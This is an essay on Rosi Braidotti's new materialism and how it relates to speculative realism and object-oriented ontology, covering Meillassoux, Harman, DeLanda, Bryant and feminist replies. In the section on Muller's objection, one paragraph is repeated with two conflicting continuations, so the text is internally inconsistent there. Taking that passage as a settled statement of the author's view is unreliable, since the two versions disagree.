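# Rosi Braidotti on new materialism, speculative realism and object-oriented ontology

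## The three theories and what divides them

Rosi Braidotti is a feminist philosopher at Utrecht University, where she was the founding professor of gender studies. She went to Paris in 1977 to study with Michel Foucault but, as she recalls in Braidotti and Vermeulen (2014), *Borrowed Energy*, felt more at home in Gilles Deleuze's seminars. In the 1990s she was among the first to write of "neo-materialism", now usually called "new materialism", a family of theories that treat matter as active and hold that language alone cannot explain bodies or society. It is often discussed with two later theories, speculative realism and object-oriented ontology (OOO). Speculative realists want to think about reality apart from its relation to human thought. Object-oriented ontologists hold that reality consists of individual objects, and that there is always more to an object than its relations. People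 discuss the three together because their defenders all reject the idea that language or human thought shapes everything we can speak of, though they agree on much less beyond that.

### Materialism and the linguistic turn

In its simplest sense, materialism is the view that matter is all there is. A materialist thinks minds are arrangements of physical stuff, just as tables and trees are, and does not believe in souls or gods. Karl Marx gave the word a social meaning. He argued that how people produce what they live on, and who owns the means of producing it, shapes their law, politics and ideas.

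In an interview with Dolphijn and van der Tuin (2012) in *New Materialism*, the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux defines a materialist as someone who holds that being does not depend on thought and that thought can know being. His definition excludes anyone who believes in a world outside the mind but doubts that we can know anything about it.

In the twentieth century, many philosophers came to believe that every question about the world has to be approached through language, a shift known as the linguistic turn. In the English-speaking analytic tradition, this meant analysing the sentences in which people state a problem. In France, and later in American humanities departments, it meant studying the signs and texts that give things their meaning, and the stronger versions held that we have no access to things apart from signs. The word "materialism" remained in use, but it could now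 refer to signs. Braidotti remembers Roland Barthes and Jacques Lacan, two leading figures of the turn, writing constantly about "the materiality of the sign". By the mid-1990s, she says, the linguistic branch of French theory had become dominant in the United States, and those who meant bodies when they said "matter" needed a clearer name for themselves.

Dolphijn and van der Tuin illustrate the complaint with the study of art. A critic formed by the linguistic turn briefly describes a work's materials and then decodes its messages. A new materialist wants to show how the material and the meaning produce each other. Dolphijn and van der Tuin report that Braidotti and the philosopher Manuel DeLanda began using the new name independently in the second half of the 1990s, though they also quote the word "neo-materialism" from a book Braidotti published in 1991.

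### Speculative realism and the argument from the distant past

Speculative realism began on 27 April 2007, when Ray Brassier and Alberto Toscano held a one-day workshop under that title at Goldsmiths, in London. The workshop brought Brassier, Iain Hamilton Grant, Graham Harman and Meillassoux together for the first time, according to Urbanomic's *Speculative Realism* (2007), but it did not found a school. The publisher's introduction to the transcript (Brassier, Grant and colleagues, *Speculative Realism*) presents four thinkers with separate projects, who all object to the human-centred foundations of continental philosophy but differ over what should replace them. According to Frieze's *Speculative Realism*, a later conference in Bristol was held partly to ask whether the label was still useful.

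The speakers did share a target, correlationism, which Meillassoux had named the year before in *After Finitude*. It is the view that we can know only the relation between thought and being, never either one alone. Its main support is an argument that Meillassoux (2011), in *Metaphysics, Speculation, Correlation*, calls the correlationist circle. If I claim to be thinking of a thing as it is apart from all thought, I am still thinking of it, so I have reached only the thing as it is thought. Meillassoux takes this argument seriously and finds it in philosophies that otherwise have little in common, some of which make consciousness one side of the relation and others language.

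He argues against it from the fact that modern physicists can date events that happened before there was life, for instance by using the steady rate at which radioactive nuclei decay. The argument runs as follows, using the dates Muller (2020) lists in *The Paradox of the Arche-Fossil*.

1. The universe is about 13.5 billion years old, and the Earth began to form about 4.6 billion years ago. Life on Earth appeared only about 3.5 billion years ago. Meillassoux calls events from before life "ancestral".
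2. A scientist who dates the formation of the Earth means that it happened then, with nobody there to notice. As Harman puts it in *Meillassoux’s Virtual Future*, cosmologists do not mean "13.5 billion years ago *for us*".
3. Correlationists cannot take the statement that way, because for them it makes no sense to speak of a thing outside every relation to thought.
4. They therefore reinterpret it. The ancestral past becomes something that scientists construct today, working backwards from present evidence. Immanuel Kant had already said that events before his own existence mean only the possibility of extending the chain of experience back from present perception.
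5. For the human past this may do, since other people lived through it while it was present. Nobody lived through the formation of the Earth. On the correlationist reading it is a past that was never present.
6. Science would then be informing us of an event that did not take place at the time of its date. Correlationists must accept this absurdity or give up their reading.

Meillassoux distinguishes events before life from events that merely go unobserved. Philosophers have long dealt with unobserved events by imagining a witness. If sunlight falls into an empty room, we say that someone would have seen it, had they been there. The obvious objection to Meillassoux is that we can say the same about the young Earth. He answers that the empty room is a gap within a world that people already experience, whereas before life there was no experience for anything to be a gap in.

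Muller has a better objection. He reduces the argument to two sentences, "Without subjects, there is no world" and "Subjects have come into being in the world", and asks whether they conflict. They do if the first means that there was no world at any time without subjects. But a Kantian cannot mean this, because Kant holds that time is part of what subjects contribute to the world they know. That world's dependence on subjects therefore has no date, while the second sentence is about something that happened in time. The contradiction comes from using "being" in two senses, one with tense and one without.

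Meillassoux anticipated this kind of charge. He replies that Kant's knowing subject exists only in living bodies, and that bodies first appeared at a certain date. This seems to me the weak point on both sides, and a newcomer to the debate may reasonably feel that neither has settled it.

Meillassoux anticipated this kind of charge. He replies that Kant's knowing subject exists only in living bodies, and that bodies first appeared at a certain date. This does not remove the double sense of "being", so Muller's point against the strict contradiction holds. The complaint about a past that was never present is harder to answer, because it concerns what the dates mean. Muller believes a Kantian can explain this too.

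Meillassoux does not rest his whole case on the distant past. He calls the problem an antinomy because both sides face a difficulty, since realists still have to answer the correlationist circle. Rutten (2024), in *Prison Break?*, a defence of correlationism, counts ancestrality as one of three arguments in *After Finitude*. Another starts from a concession. Correlationists must admit that we can find no reason why the relation between thought and being has to exist, because otherwise they would be saying that it is all there could ever be. Meillassoux treats this ignorance as knowledge of reality itself. He concludes that there is no reason for that relation or for anything else, and that whatever exists could change or vanish without one. From this he hopes to show that mathematics describes a world without us, though he told Dolphijn and van der Tuin that he had not yet taken that step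 in the book.

### Fire, cotton and object-oriented ontology

Meillassoux wants to get past the limit Kant set on knowledge. Harman, the founder of OOO, keeps the limit and extends it to everything. In *On Vicarious Causation* (Harman 2007), he complains that philosophers worry endlessly about the gap between people and the world but have nothing to say about fire and cotton. The medieval theologian al-Ghazali used the same example to argue that God, not the fire, makes cotton burn.

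When a flame burns a ball of cotton, the cotton's colour, smell and texture need not affect the burning. The flame engages with only a few of the cotton's features, as does a person looking at it, though not the same ones. Harman therefore distinguishes two kinds of object. The real cotton exists whatever else is going on around it. The sensual cotton is the cotton as it appears in an encounter with something else, and it exists only as long as the encounter does. Harman uses "withdrawal" to mean that there is always more to the real object than anything that meets it can reach.

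Harman takes the real object from Martin Heidegger's analysis of tools. We rely on a hammer without attending to it, and when it breaks we discover there was more to it than we had noticed. Heidegger's readers usually conclude that using things comes before theorizing about them. Harman replies that we also miss most of the hammer when we use it, and that the same is true of contact between things without minds, such as rocks and windows. He takes the sensual object from Edmund Husserl, who observed that we see the same tree through all its changing appearances.

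If real objects always withdraw, Harman has to explain how fire can burn cotton. He says that real objects affect each other indirectly, through a stand-in, and calls this "vicarious" causation. A real object touches only the sensual version of another, and it does so inside a third object, the relation that the two form. In the seventeenth century, Nicolas Malebranche had God make all such connections, whereas Harman wants a local go-between in each case. It is much less clear how contact with the sensual cotton leaves the real cotton in ashes, and in 2007 Harman wrote that real objects connect "through unknown vicarious means". A sceptic can add that the example proves only the truism that not every property of a thing matters to every interaction, which falls far short of showing that the fire never touches the cotton.

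Harman often uses physical things such as hammers and cotton as examples, but in *Materialism is Not the Solution* (2014) he rejects the word "materialism". He finds two kinds of materialism, both going back to the earliest Greek philosophers. In one, everything comes down to basic physical elements. In the other, individual things are temporary formations within a single moving whole. His counter-example is Lake Michigan, which remains even as water evaporates and rivers flow in. The lake is not identical with the molecules that happen to be in it. It is also not just a watery region of some larger flow, because it stays distinct from its surroundings and has effects that no droplet has. The lake's structure, or form, is what lasts, and Harman thinks that materialists of both kinds overlook it.

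Graham Harman called his alternative to materialism "formalism" in 2014, but by 2016 he had settled on "immaterialism", a term that does not refer to spirits. In *Immaterialism*, he describes new materialism as the school that people most often confuse with his own.

### Loose borders and two disputes

They had some excuse. When Dolphijn and van der Tuin published the first book-length study of new materialism in 2012, they interviewed four thinkers as its leading representatives: Braidotti, DeLanda, the physicist and feminist theorist Karen Barad, and Meillassoux, who had spoken at Goldsmiths five years earlier. The book appeared in the New Metaphysics series, edited by Harman and Bruno Latour, the French theorist of science. Dolphijn and van der Tuin told Meillassoux that they saw no reason to count him in or out. In the interview, he said that materialism is not a form of vitalism, and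 he classed Deleuze, the philosopher to whom Braidotti and DeLanda owe most, among those who project features of the human subject onto the world.

The same series had published Levi Bryant's *The Democracy of Objects* (2011). Bryant began as a follower of Deleuze who held that relations come first, but a few weeks of arguing with Harman by email convinced him that his theory had to include things that exist independently of their relations.

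The plainest division between the camps is still whether relations or individual things come first. Barad holds that separate things do not exist before they interact, and emerge only through what Barad calls "intra-action". Braidotti is on this side too, since she describes a single matter that is always in process. In *Agential and Speculative Realism*, Harman objects that if a thing is nothing more than its present relations, it has nothing in reserve and could never become different. Barad can reply that relations are themselves activities, so change is there from the start. Harman thinks this asserts change without explaining it. But he has the opposite problem, because he starts with separate things and has to explain how they ever affect one another.

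The political theorist Jane Bennett suggested a compromise in which philosophers would alternate between attending to objects and attending to relations. Harman rejected it because Bennett had described objects as "swirls" within a "throbbing whole", which he thought gave the whole priority over objects.

The camps also disagree, though along different lines, about whether philosophy needs a theory of the subject, the one who thinks and speaks. Harman and Barad both refuse to divide the world into human thinkers and dead matter, and Harman accuses Meillassoux of keeping that division. Bryant titles his introduction "Towards a Finally Subjectless Object". He grants that disputes about knowledge are political, because they help decide who may speak and govern, but he insists that what an object is does not depend on anyone's access to it. Braidotti thinks philosophy cannot do without the subject.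 She wants a materialism that can account for people, who in her view think with their whole bodies and from a particular place in the world.

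## How Braidotti's materialism works

Braidotti explained this materialism in the long interview that opens the 2012 book by Dolphijn and van der Tuin, two of her colleagues at Utrecht. They begin by crediting her with coining "neo-materialism" in her 2000 chapter on Deleuze and feminist theory.

### Where the name came from

Braidotti had already used the name in her first book, *Patterns of Dissonance* (1991), which grew out of her doctoral thesis. She wrote of "the neo-materialism of Foucault" and counted it, along with Deleuze's new idea of materiality, as a point of no return for feminist theory. Three years later, in *Nomadic Subjects*, she described "a new materialist theory of the text". That phrase now seems odd, since new materialists define themselves partly by their impatience with theories of texts. In the 2000 chapter she used the name for her own full position, a theory of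 how human beings think as bodies.

DeLanda had meanwhile put "neo-materialist" in the subtitle of a 1996 essay on Deleuze and geology, and in their interview with him, Dolphijn and van der Tuin credit him with introducing the term there. But Braidotti had used it in print five years before DeLanda's essay and nine years before her own chapter, so the term first appeared in neither text. The dates are consistent with her first using it for something she saw in Foucault, and with her and DeLanda each later making it the name of a theory. Someone else may have used it before either of them.

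Braidotti explains that she did not need the name sooner because everybody in the circles where she studied was already a materialist. She traces this agreement to the French Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser, whose students believed by the 1980s that they had to redefine materialism. They wanted to stay loyal to Marx while taking in psychoanalysis and the changes in capitalism since his day. She counts Deleuze among these students, along with Foucault and Étienne Balibar, but this is loose, because Deleuze studied at the Sorbonne and Althusser taught elsewhere. The theorists of language also called themselves materialists, so the word was "both a necessity and a banality" and distinguished nobody until the theorists of language and the theorists of the body diverged. Even then, she recalls in *The Matter of the Posthuman* (2016), the change came gradually, as readers rediscovered Deleuze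 after neglecting him for decades.

### What feminists added

Braidotti gives feminists as much credit as she gives Deleuze. She starts with Simone de Beauvoir, who described living in a body that other people have already given a meaning. Beauvoir's successors combined such descriptions with Marxist questions about power. The American poet Adrienne Rich then called for a "politics of location", in which thinkers would account for the body and social position from which they speak. In 1988 Donna Haraway, a biologist turned theorist of science, made a similar demand of scientists. She thought that everyone sees from a particular position, and that people who admit this are easier to hold to account than those who pretend otherwise.

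Braidotti uses these ideas against what she calls universalism. A philosopher who writes about "man" or "the subject" has usually generalized from a few people, most of them male and white, and left out the bodies and places that would reveal this. She objects that this produces poor knowledge. She also considers it unethical, because people who analyse a system of power normally have a position in it and should answer for that position.

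She denies that this makes truth relative to the speaker, because a location is a real place in space, time and society that other people can examine. The reply is fair but incomplete. Knowing a speaker's location does not tell us whether the speaker is right, and somebody still has to compare the partial views. Braidotti says little in the interview about how to do this.

Braidotti takes a further argument from the philosopher Luce Irigaray, one of her teachers. Irigaray points out that every thinker was born of a woman, so the conditions of thought include something bodily. Philosophers have often left this out by describing the thinking self as if it were its own origin. Irigaray calls this bodily condition the "sensible transcendental". "Transcendental" is Kant's word for what makes experience possible, and Irigaray extends it to the mother's body, which Kant would not have included.

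### One matter that varies

Because Braidotti treats thinkers as bodies, she needs an account of what bodies are, and she draws on Baruch Spinoza for it. René Descartes had divided the world into minds and matter and then struggled to explain how a decision can move an arm. Spinoza answered in the 1670s that there is only one substance, and that a mind and its body are the same thing understood in two ways. Braidotti reads him through Deleuze and through another of her teachers, Genevieve Lloyd. In *Reading Spinoza Now* (2025), she and Lloyd were still discussing how Spinoza ties reason to imagination and emotion.

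This view is monism. Braidotti argues that a single matter can still take different forms, because difference is "a verb or process of becoming" within it. For her, this process comes first and things such as cats and dogs result from it, whereas we usually think of difference as a comparison between finished things. A single violin string similarly produces many notes by vibrating in different ways. But a violin needs a player, and Braidotti holds that nothing outside matter sets it in motion or directs it, a principle that Deleuze calls immanence.

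She also borrows from Deleuze the medieval idea of univocity, that "being" has the same sense for a stone as for a person. In the European tradition, she argues, "different from" came to mean "less than", so that woman was a lesser man and the animal a lesser human. Univocity appeals to feminists because if matter has no standard version, nobody is a departure from it. But a factory owner could accept all this and still pay women less, which is one reason Braidotti never relies on metaphysics alone to achieve political change.

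Braidotti defines the human body as "a point of overlap between the physical, the symbolic, and the sociological", rather than as a biological object with culture added or a product of culture. In *Affirming the Affirmative*, an essay on Deleuze and his co-author Félix Guattari, she calls this position an "anti-essentialist bodily materialism", meaning that bodies matter a great deal but have no fixed essence.

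Braidotti's own examples of bodies that differ in this way come from *Between the No Longer and the Not Yet*, where she sets the muscles of Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator beside the frail bodies of the workers whose sweat and blood fuel the technological revolution, and adds that "one does not stir without the other". Suppose that one of these workers solders circuit boards on the night shift, and that the film studio runs on computers she helped to build. She and the star have the same kinds of tissue and the same need for sleep. He has a trainer and a doctor, and his body grows stronger and earns more, while her back and eyes get worse. A doctor could measure the difference, an economist could trace it to wages, and a critic could point out that audiences admire his body and never see hers. Braidotti would say that all three are describing the body itself, and that wages have physically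 changed it.

The difference between the two people can still change. If the worker falls ill or joins a union, what she can do changes, and the studio may notice. They remain what Braidotti calls "variations on a common matter" in *Transversal Posthumanities* (2019), and they differ all the more because each helps to make the other what they are. Still, the case explains her theory better than it supports it. Someone who believes in separate individuals could accept every fact in the case and conclude only that two people have affected each other.

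### Power, and what to do with it

In the 2000 chapter, Braidotti explains how a person can be a subject without a soul or a fixed essence. She starts with "a piece of meat activated by electric waves of desire", which takes in influences from outside and expresses them as feelings and actions. Memory allows it to remain the same someone as it changes. A subject is thus a capacity to affect other things and be affected by them, and this capacity comes in degrees. Braidotti learned from psychoanalysis that such a subject is never fully unified or fully known to itself. She calls it "nomadic" because class, race, sex and age all shape it at once without fixing it permanently.

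Braidotti uses two Latin terms from Spinoza for the ways power works on this capacity. *Potestas* is power that restricts or commands, as when the supervisor enforces the quota on the night shift. *Potentia* is the power to act. The worker gained some of it in the same factory, where she developed steady hands and met a hundred colleagues with the same complaint. Braidotti combines these terms with Foucault's argument that power produces people as well as repressing them. Because both kinds of power are present in the same situation, she does not expect to find a place free of power from which to resist.

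Her ethics follows from this. She distinguishes ethics from morality, which deals in rules, and defines it as seeking out relations "that enhance our power to act in the world", as Harvard's Graduate School of Design quotes her. She wants people to make an alternative to the factory as well as criticize it. The materials for an alternative are in what Deleuze calls the virtual, which is real in a situation though nobody has yet acted on it, like the workers' ability to strike, which they have even on nights when they work.

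For Braidotti, the work requires people to give up habits and identities they are fond of, which she compares to shedding an old skin. They also have to do it together, through what Lloyd and Moira Gatens call "collective imaginings". The work need not take the form of protest. Braidotti accepts that religious devotion can support political action, so she doubts that the European model, which equates women's emancipation with sexual freedom, applies everywhere.

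Spinoza's vocabulary leaves a difficulty, because a gang also increases its members' power to act. Braidotti can answer that domination reduces the power of the people subjected to it, and that she wants relations that strengthen everyone in them. This answer rules out the gang but helps less when two groups with decent claims want the same land or money. She is aware that grassroots activity can serve any politics. In *Transversal Posthumanities* she praises the artists and activists who use digital tools outside the big institutions, and notes in a parenthesis that a sizeable number of them are right-wing. She relies on commitments to social justice and future generations to choose between alternatives, and people can hold those commitments without being monists.

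### Starting from people or from rocks

DeLanda also learned from Deleuze and thinks that matter organizes itself, but his starting point is the opposite of Braidotti's. He told Dolphijn and van der Tuin that any materialist must start from a material world that exists independently of our minds. He first asks what gives mountains and rivers their lasting identity if minds do not. Aristotle attributed that identity to essences, but DeLanda attributes it to history, and he uses sandstone to explain how. A river sorts pebbles and grains into layers, and then a cement forms between them and binds them into a rock with properties that the loose grains lacked. He finds the same two steps in languages, where sounds and words accumulate over centuries until an academy fixes them in dictionaries.

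DeLanda describes a process by which a particular thing comes to be one thing and stays that way. Braidotti's account lacks this, since she says that things are variations within one matter. The drawback of DeLanda's account is that it reaches people late. He agrees that materialists need a theory of the subject, and he would build it up from raw sensations of colour, sound and smell, which habit then structures. He hoped that artificial neural networks would help, though in 2012 he put them at the level of insects.

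The two starting points are compatible, since Braidotti can accept that rocks existed before people and DeLanda does not deny that geologists have bodies. They disagree about whether it matters who is asking. DeLanda is impatient with theories about how other people's theories came about, which he blames for the postmodernists' idealism. Braidotti thinks a philosopher who ignores who is asking will probably assume, without noticing, that the asker is a particular kind of man.

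### Sexual difference as a place to begin

The same contrast appears when they discuss the sexes. DeLanda treats "male" and "female" as a problem in statistics. He says that any secondary sexual characteristic, measured across a large population, produces two overlapping curves. The sexes look like two distinct categories only when people ignore the overlap and compare the averages. He allows one exception, the capacity to bear children.

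For Braidotti, sexual difference is "the situated corporeal location that one starts from", not a matter of how traits are spread across a population. A woman who begins to think about politics already has a certain body and a history of how others have treated people with such bodies. She has to begin there, but that doesn't mean she must end there. Braidotti speaks "as a woman" to improve women's lives, but she denies that all women share an essence, since age, class and race divide them.

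Braidotti disagrees with Irigaray, who treats sexual difference as a metaphysical question and the horizon of all feminist theory. Braidotti learned from Deleuze to doubt that sexual difference needs a metaphysics. She treats it as an ethical question about what people can become, starting from where they are, even if they leave the original difference behind.

She disagrees more sharply with the American philosopher Judith Butler. On her reading, Butler treats sexual difference as a problem to overcome and gender, the set of social norms that sorts people into men and women, as the basic form of power. In *The Matter of the Posthuman*, Braidotti calls this view "quite simply a conceptual error". She argues that gender is a historical device that captures a sexuality that precedes and exceeds it. Butler's work of the 1990s contains a reply, which is that anyone who describes a sexuality prior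 to gender uses words and categories that gender has already shaped. This reply has the same form as the correlationist circle, and Braidotti, like Meillassoux, does not accept that it settles the matter.

She weakens her case, though, by claiming that bodily matter in every species is "always already sexed". Bacteria reproduce by dividing, so "sexuality" can cover them only if it means something like the power of living things to generate and vary. In that sense, it has little to do with the difference between women and men that she started from.

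### Zoe, geo and techno

Braidotti's interest in other species also has a feminist source. In *Transpositions* (2006) she wrote that "my gender, historically speaking, never quite made it into full humanity", so she felt no great loyalty to the category. She uses the Greek word *zoe* for life beyond the human and *bios* for life as humans organize it. She wants a "*zoe*-centred egalitarianism" in which other living things count for their own sake.

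Braidotti recognizes that businesses already blur the line between humans and other species for profit. Companies patent seeds and trade in genetic data, and engineers who build robots value a dog's nose or a dolphin's sonar as highly as human eyesight. They rank species by what they can do and have stopped treating humans as special. Blurring the line is therefore not liberating in itself, and Braidotti's egalitarianism is a protest against this commercial version of it.

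In 2019 she published the book *Posthuman Knowledge* and the article *Transversal Posthumanities*, in which she applies the idea to scholars. She argues that the knower is now an assemblage of "zoe/geo/techno" factors (living things, the Earth and technology), with humans among them, rather than a lone individual. In environmental research, this assemblage includes soil, weather and water. In the digital humanities, where scholars use computers to study texts and archives, the knower is "AI-mediated".

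This remark could mean that a historian who finds a pattern in a million scanned pages could not have found it without the software, which nobody will dispute. It could also mean that the software is itself part of the knower. Braidotti leans towards the second reading, since she calls such things "partners in knowledge production" and says that thinking is not a human privilege, but her examples establish only the first. The second reading also creates a problem for the politics of location, which demanded that thinkers answer for where they stand, because the historian is the one who has to answer for the pattern if it turns out to be a scanning error.

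Her more recent writing puts the responsibility back on people. In *Posthuman Ethics for AI* (2025), Braidotti repeats that all living things are embodied and exist through their relations, and that humans have always lived mixed up with bacteria, animals and tools. She also asks which humans companies mean when they promise to enhance "humanity" with AI. She argues that the word never fully included women, migrants, disabled people and the colonized, and that systems trained on data about the majority can treat them as noise. "We" may be in this together, she writes, "but 'we' are not one and the same." She does not reject AI, but she wants public regulation of it, along the lines the European Commission has proposed, and systems that marginalized groups can use for their own purposes.

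## Her case against speculative realism and object-oriented ontology, and the replies

Braidotti made her case against both theories in *Borrowed Energy*, an August 2014 interview in the art magazine *Frieze*. Artists had taken up speculative realism surprisingly quickly, and her interviewer, the cultural theorist Timotheus Vermeulen, asked whether an interest in matter was what she and the speculative realists had in common. She agreed up to a point. She knew the work of Bryant, Harman and Timothy Morton best, and thought that by treating objects as self-organizing they "extend our thinking about the limits of the human subject".

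All three of these writers are object-oriented ontologists, so when Braidotti talks about "the speculative realists", she mostly means OOO. However, the argument about correlationism that she attacks comes from Meillassoux.

### Self-organizing objects

Her first complaint is that none of this is new. Donna Haraway and the media theorist Jussi Parikka had for years described objects as self-organizing. Readers of Spinoza and Deleuze, and feminists from Beauvoir onwards, had long written about the continuity between mind and matter and between bodies and the world.

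The complaint depends on describing Harman's objects as "self-organizing", which is not what he means by an object. A thing organizes itself when its own parts produce and maintain its order, as in a whirlpool or a living cell. A hammer is organized by a toolmaker, but Harman still counts it as an object. He would also count a unicorn or Popeye, because he requires only that there be more to a thing than its parts and its effects. He also thinks that stability is normal and real change rare, which is nearly the opposite of Braidotti's view of matter.

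The word fits Bryant better. In *The Democracy of Objects* he borrows a distinction from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, between systems that organize themselves and produce their own parts, such as cells, and things that something else produces, such as rocks.

So Braidotti both praises and criticizes Harman for an idea he does not hold. Harman's distinctive idea is that cotton withdraws from fire just as it withdraws from us. He did not get this from Haraway, who thinks partners do not exist before they relate to each other.

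### Who gets left out

Braidotti is angriest about footnotes. She recites one dismissal, "The Deleuzian quest, even process ontology really, is correlationist", and asks how anyone can dismiss a whole field that way. She accuses Bryant of dismissing the feminism of the 1970s, which she calls a galaxy, as if it were something their mothers did. She says she has read these authors and doubts that they have read her.

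Braidotti is right about the label, since Deleuze makes large claims about reality itself and Meillassoux's objection is a different one, that Deleuze projects the human subject onto the world. But it is unfair to suggest that Bryant ignored Deleuze, because Bryant published a book on him in 2008.

Her case is stronger on feminism. Vermeulen remarks in his introduction that almost all speculative realists are men, and that Bryant and Steven Shaviro acknowledge a disregard for race and gender among their colleagues. Citing little feminist work can make the history that accompanies a theory false, even if it doesn't make the theory itself false, and speculative realists rely on a history in which philosophers since Kant have hardly looked past the human mind.

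### Whether a thinking body escapes correlationism

Braidotti thinks this history is a caricature. It criticizes the picture of a mind that looks out at a world and wonders how to reach it, but she says "no serious critical thinker" works with that picture any more. Those who turned to Spinoza don't, since they hold that "the entire body thinks", and a body is already in the world.

Even if Braidotti is right that bodies do the thinking, the correlationist circle still works with bodies in place of minds. Anyone who describes a stone as it is apart from all bodies is using a body to do so, and a correlationist can conclude that we only ever have access to the stone as bodies encounter it.

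Braidotti comes close to stating that version herself. She tells Vermeulen that "we experience everything from a position that is human" and that nobody can step outside "the slab of matter that you inhabit". She explains this limit with the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles's distinction between anthropocentrism and anthropomorphism. Anthropocentrism is the belief that humans are the centre or measure of things, and people can give it up, as Braidotti thinks the market already has. Anthropomorphism usually means seeing human traits in things that lack them, but here it means perceiving and imagining from within a human form, which nobody can stop doing by an act of will. For example, a person using sonar copied from a bat's still reads the echoes off a screen with human eyes.

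This does not make her a correlationist, because knowing from a particular position need not limit what we can know about. Braidotti claims to know a good deal about the world apart from us, for instance that there is one matter and that it organizes itself. Harman also combines realism with a limit on access, since he holds that objects are withdrawn.

She therefore has an answer to Meillassoux's argument from events before life, although she does not discuss the argument in the interview. When a geologist dates the formation of the Earth, Braidotti can take the date literally, because matter existed then and bodies able to date it later emerged from that same matter. The geologist's laboratory and sample affect what she can find out, but not when the Earth formed. It is harder to explain how people who can only know the world from within their own bodies could know that *all* matter is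 one and self-organizing, including matter that no body has ever encountered. The geologist can use decay rates as evidence, but for this claim Braidotti relies on Spinoza, who argued for a single substance from definitions rather than from any particular person's position.

In her later Tanner Lectures at Yale, *Posthuman, All Too Human* (2017), Braidotti calls all matter "intelligent and self-organizing", but in the same paragraph she says that intelligence is spread across "all living matter" and technological networks. If only these are intelligent, there was a time before thought, and she can accept the geologist's date without difficulty. If all matter is intelligent, the early Earth was too, and Meillassoux can make the same accusation against her that he makes against Deleuze.

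Braidotti's last charge in the interview is that speculative realists are "really speaking from nowhere, though they try to hide it". Harman can deny this where objects are concerned, because in his theory fire and people each meet only part of the cotton, so nothing has a view from nowhere. But Braidotti is asking about authors, and Harman's account of cotton does not explain why nearly all the speculative realists were men, or show whether this affected what they thought worth writing about.

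### Politics without a subject

Braidotti's lectures give an example of what she thinks a theory without subjects would miss. Industrial greenhouses can look like moon stations, but unregistered migrants, who move from site to site with the harvest, pick most of the produce. A philosopher could list the plastic, pumps, tomatoes and pickers as objects without mentioning that some people own the greenhouse and others can be deported from it. Leaving out the subject, she says, "would just beg the question", because the first thing to ask about a crisis that "we" share is who "we" are. Lists of relations can have the same fault, a complaint that *there are no extinctions in relations without bodies* makes about theories closer to her own.

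She has also argued, more harshly, that object-oriented ontologists who claim to need no theory of the subject dismiss feminism, postcolonial thought and work on race and ecology, and have no comment on the panic and elation that new technology and a changing climate produce. This is wrong about Morton, one of the three writers she said she knew best. Morton's *Hyperobjects* (2013) is largely about global warming, and the title is Morton's word for things too spread out in time and space for anyone to see whole. In her Yale lectures, Braidotti herself lists hyperobjects among the things that humanities scholars now study.

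In *Transversal Posthumanities*, Braidotti extends the complaint to Bruno Latour. She counts him among the "techno-scientific posthumanists" who replace the subject with "an inhuman kind of rationalism", whereas she wants "posthuman subjects worthy of our times". Latour is an odd target because he defines things by what they do to one another, which puts him nearer to her than to Harman on relations. The book she cites, *Facing Gaia*, is a set of lectures on the politics of climate change, in which he asks who is fighting whom over which land without using the kind of theory she thinks this requires.

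Neither Harman nor Bryant seems to have replied to Braidotti directly, but Bryant had given a general defence in *The Democracy of Objects* three years before the interview. He uses "subjectless object" to mean an object that does not exist merely for a subject. People stay in the theory as objects among others, and he adopts a slogan from the game designer and philosopher Ian Bogost, that all things equally exist but do not exist equally. He also makes a political complaint, that critics who study only texts and signs overlook roads, power lines, diseases and water supplies, which do much to shape how people live together. The greenhouse example supports both Bryant and Braidotti. The pickers are vulnerable because of their legal status and other people's prejudice, but also because of the heat under the plastic and the distance to the nearest town.

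Bryant's defence shows that leaving the subject out of an ontology does not commit anyone to ignoring politics. Chemists' theories also leave out subjects, yet many chemists campaign against pollution. Whether object-oriented philosophers notice politics in practice is a separate question, and a story from the artist and theorist Katherine Behar is relevant to it.

As Behar retells it, Bogost had written a small program that displayed pictures of assorted objects from the internet on a website advertising an OOO symposium. Bryant told him that a colleague had shown the site to her dean, at a women's college, and that a picture of a woman in a bunny suit had come up. The dean decided that OOO was all about objectification. Bogost solved the problem by changing the search to skip pictures tagged with words such as "woman" and "girl". A display meant to suggest the variety of everything that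 exists now deliberately left out women. This is a fair example of what Braidotti means by speaking from nowhere, though nothing in the theory required the exclusion.

### Feminists who want realism

Behar proposed an object-oriented feminism that begins with people whom others have treated as objects. If there is always more to an object than the uses others make of it, the same is true of a person whom somebody uses as a thing, and feminists can draw on this idea.

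The philosopher Katerina Kolozova went further. She thinks feminists spent too long treating gender only as culture, and she sees realism as a way out. *After the “Speculative Turn”* (2016), which she edited with Eileen Joy, collects feminist essays on the new realisms, including Nina Power's on sexism and rationalism and Michael O'Rourke's on queer theory, "Girls Welcome!!!". The collection does not endorse OOO, and some of its contributors criticize it, but it does count against the suggestion that a feminist has to choose between her politics and a theory of reality that does not start from the subject.

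Braidotti agrees with Kolozova about culture, as Braidotti's quarrel with Butler shows, but they disagree about the self. Kolozova argues that feminists trained in French theory have been too quick to equate a unified self with domination. She has Braidotti in mind, among others, because Braidotti's nomadic subject is never fully unified.

### Whether anything is held in reserve

The most detailed object-oriented reply to Braidotti also concerns the unity of the self. According to this reply, OOO never got rid of the human subject. People are components of many real objects, and denying them a higher rank does not mean denying that they exist. An object-oriented philosopher can accept much of what Braidotti says about subjects, including that they are partly made up of non-human things and always act from a particular position, but rejects her claim that a subject consists of its relations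 within one matter. On this view, her claim leaves her unable to explain how a subject is finite, acts or changes, and therefore unable to explain dissent.

Braidotti calls the posthuman subject finite, but she also immerses it in constant flows and connects it to a cosmic, infinite outside. In Spinoza's system a person is a mode, or state, of the one substance and exists only in it, so it is hard to say where the person stops, whereas Harman's objects have definite edges. But this objection wrongly assumes that a finite thing must be separate from what it exists in. A wave has a certain height and length without being separate from the sea. Spinoza calls a thing finite when another thing of the same kind can limit it, and he tells bodies apart by the pattern of motion their parts keep up among themselves.

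Braidotti has more trouble explaining agency. Spinoza held that everything follows necessarily from its causes, and she describes the subject as the effect of encounters and desires that it does not control. A Spinozist will answer that people are freer the more their actions follow from their own nature rather than from outside pressure. Many philosophers accept something like this, but it requires each person to have a nature of their own, and Braidotti speaks of a single force present in all living matter. OOO gives each person an essence that nothing else can exhaust. It is doubtful whether this amounts to agency, since a pebble has such an essence too, and people cannot inspect or choose theirs.

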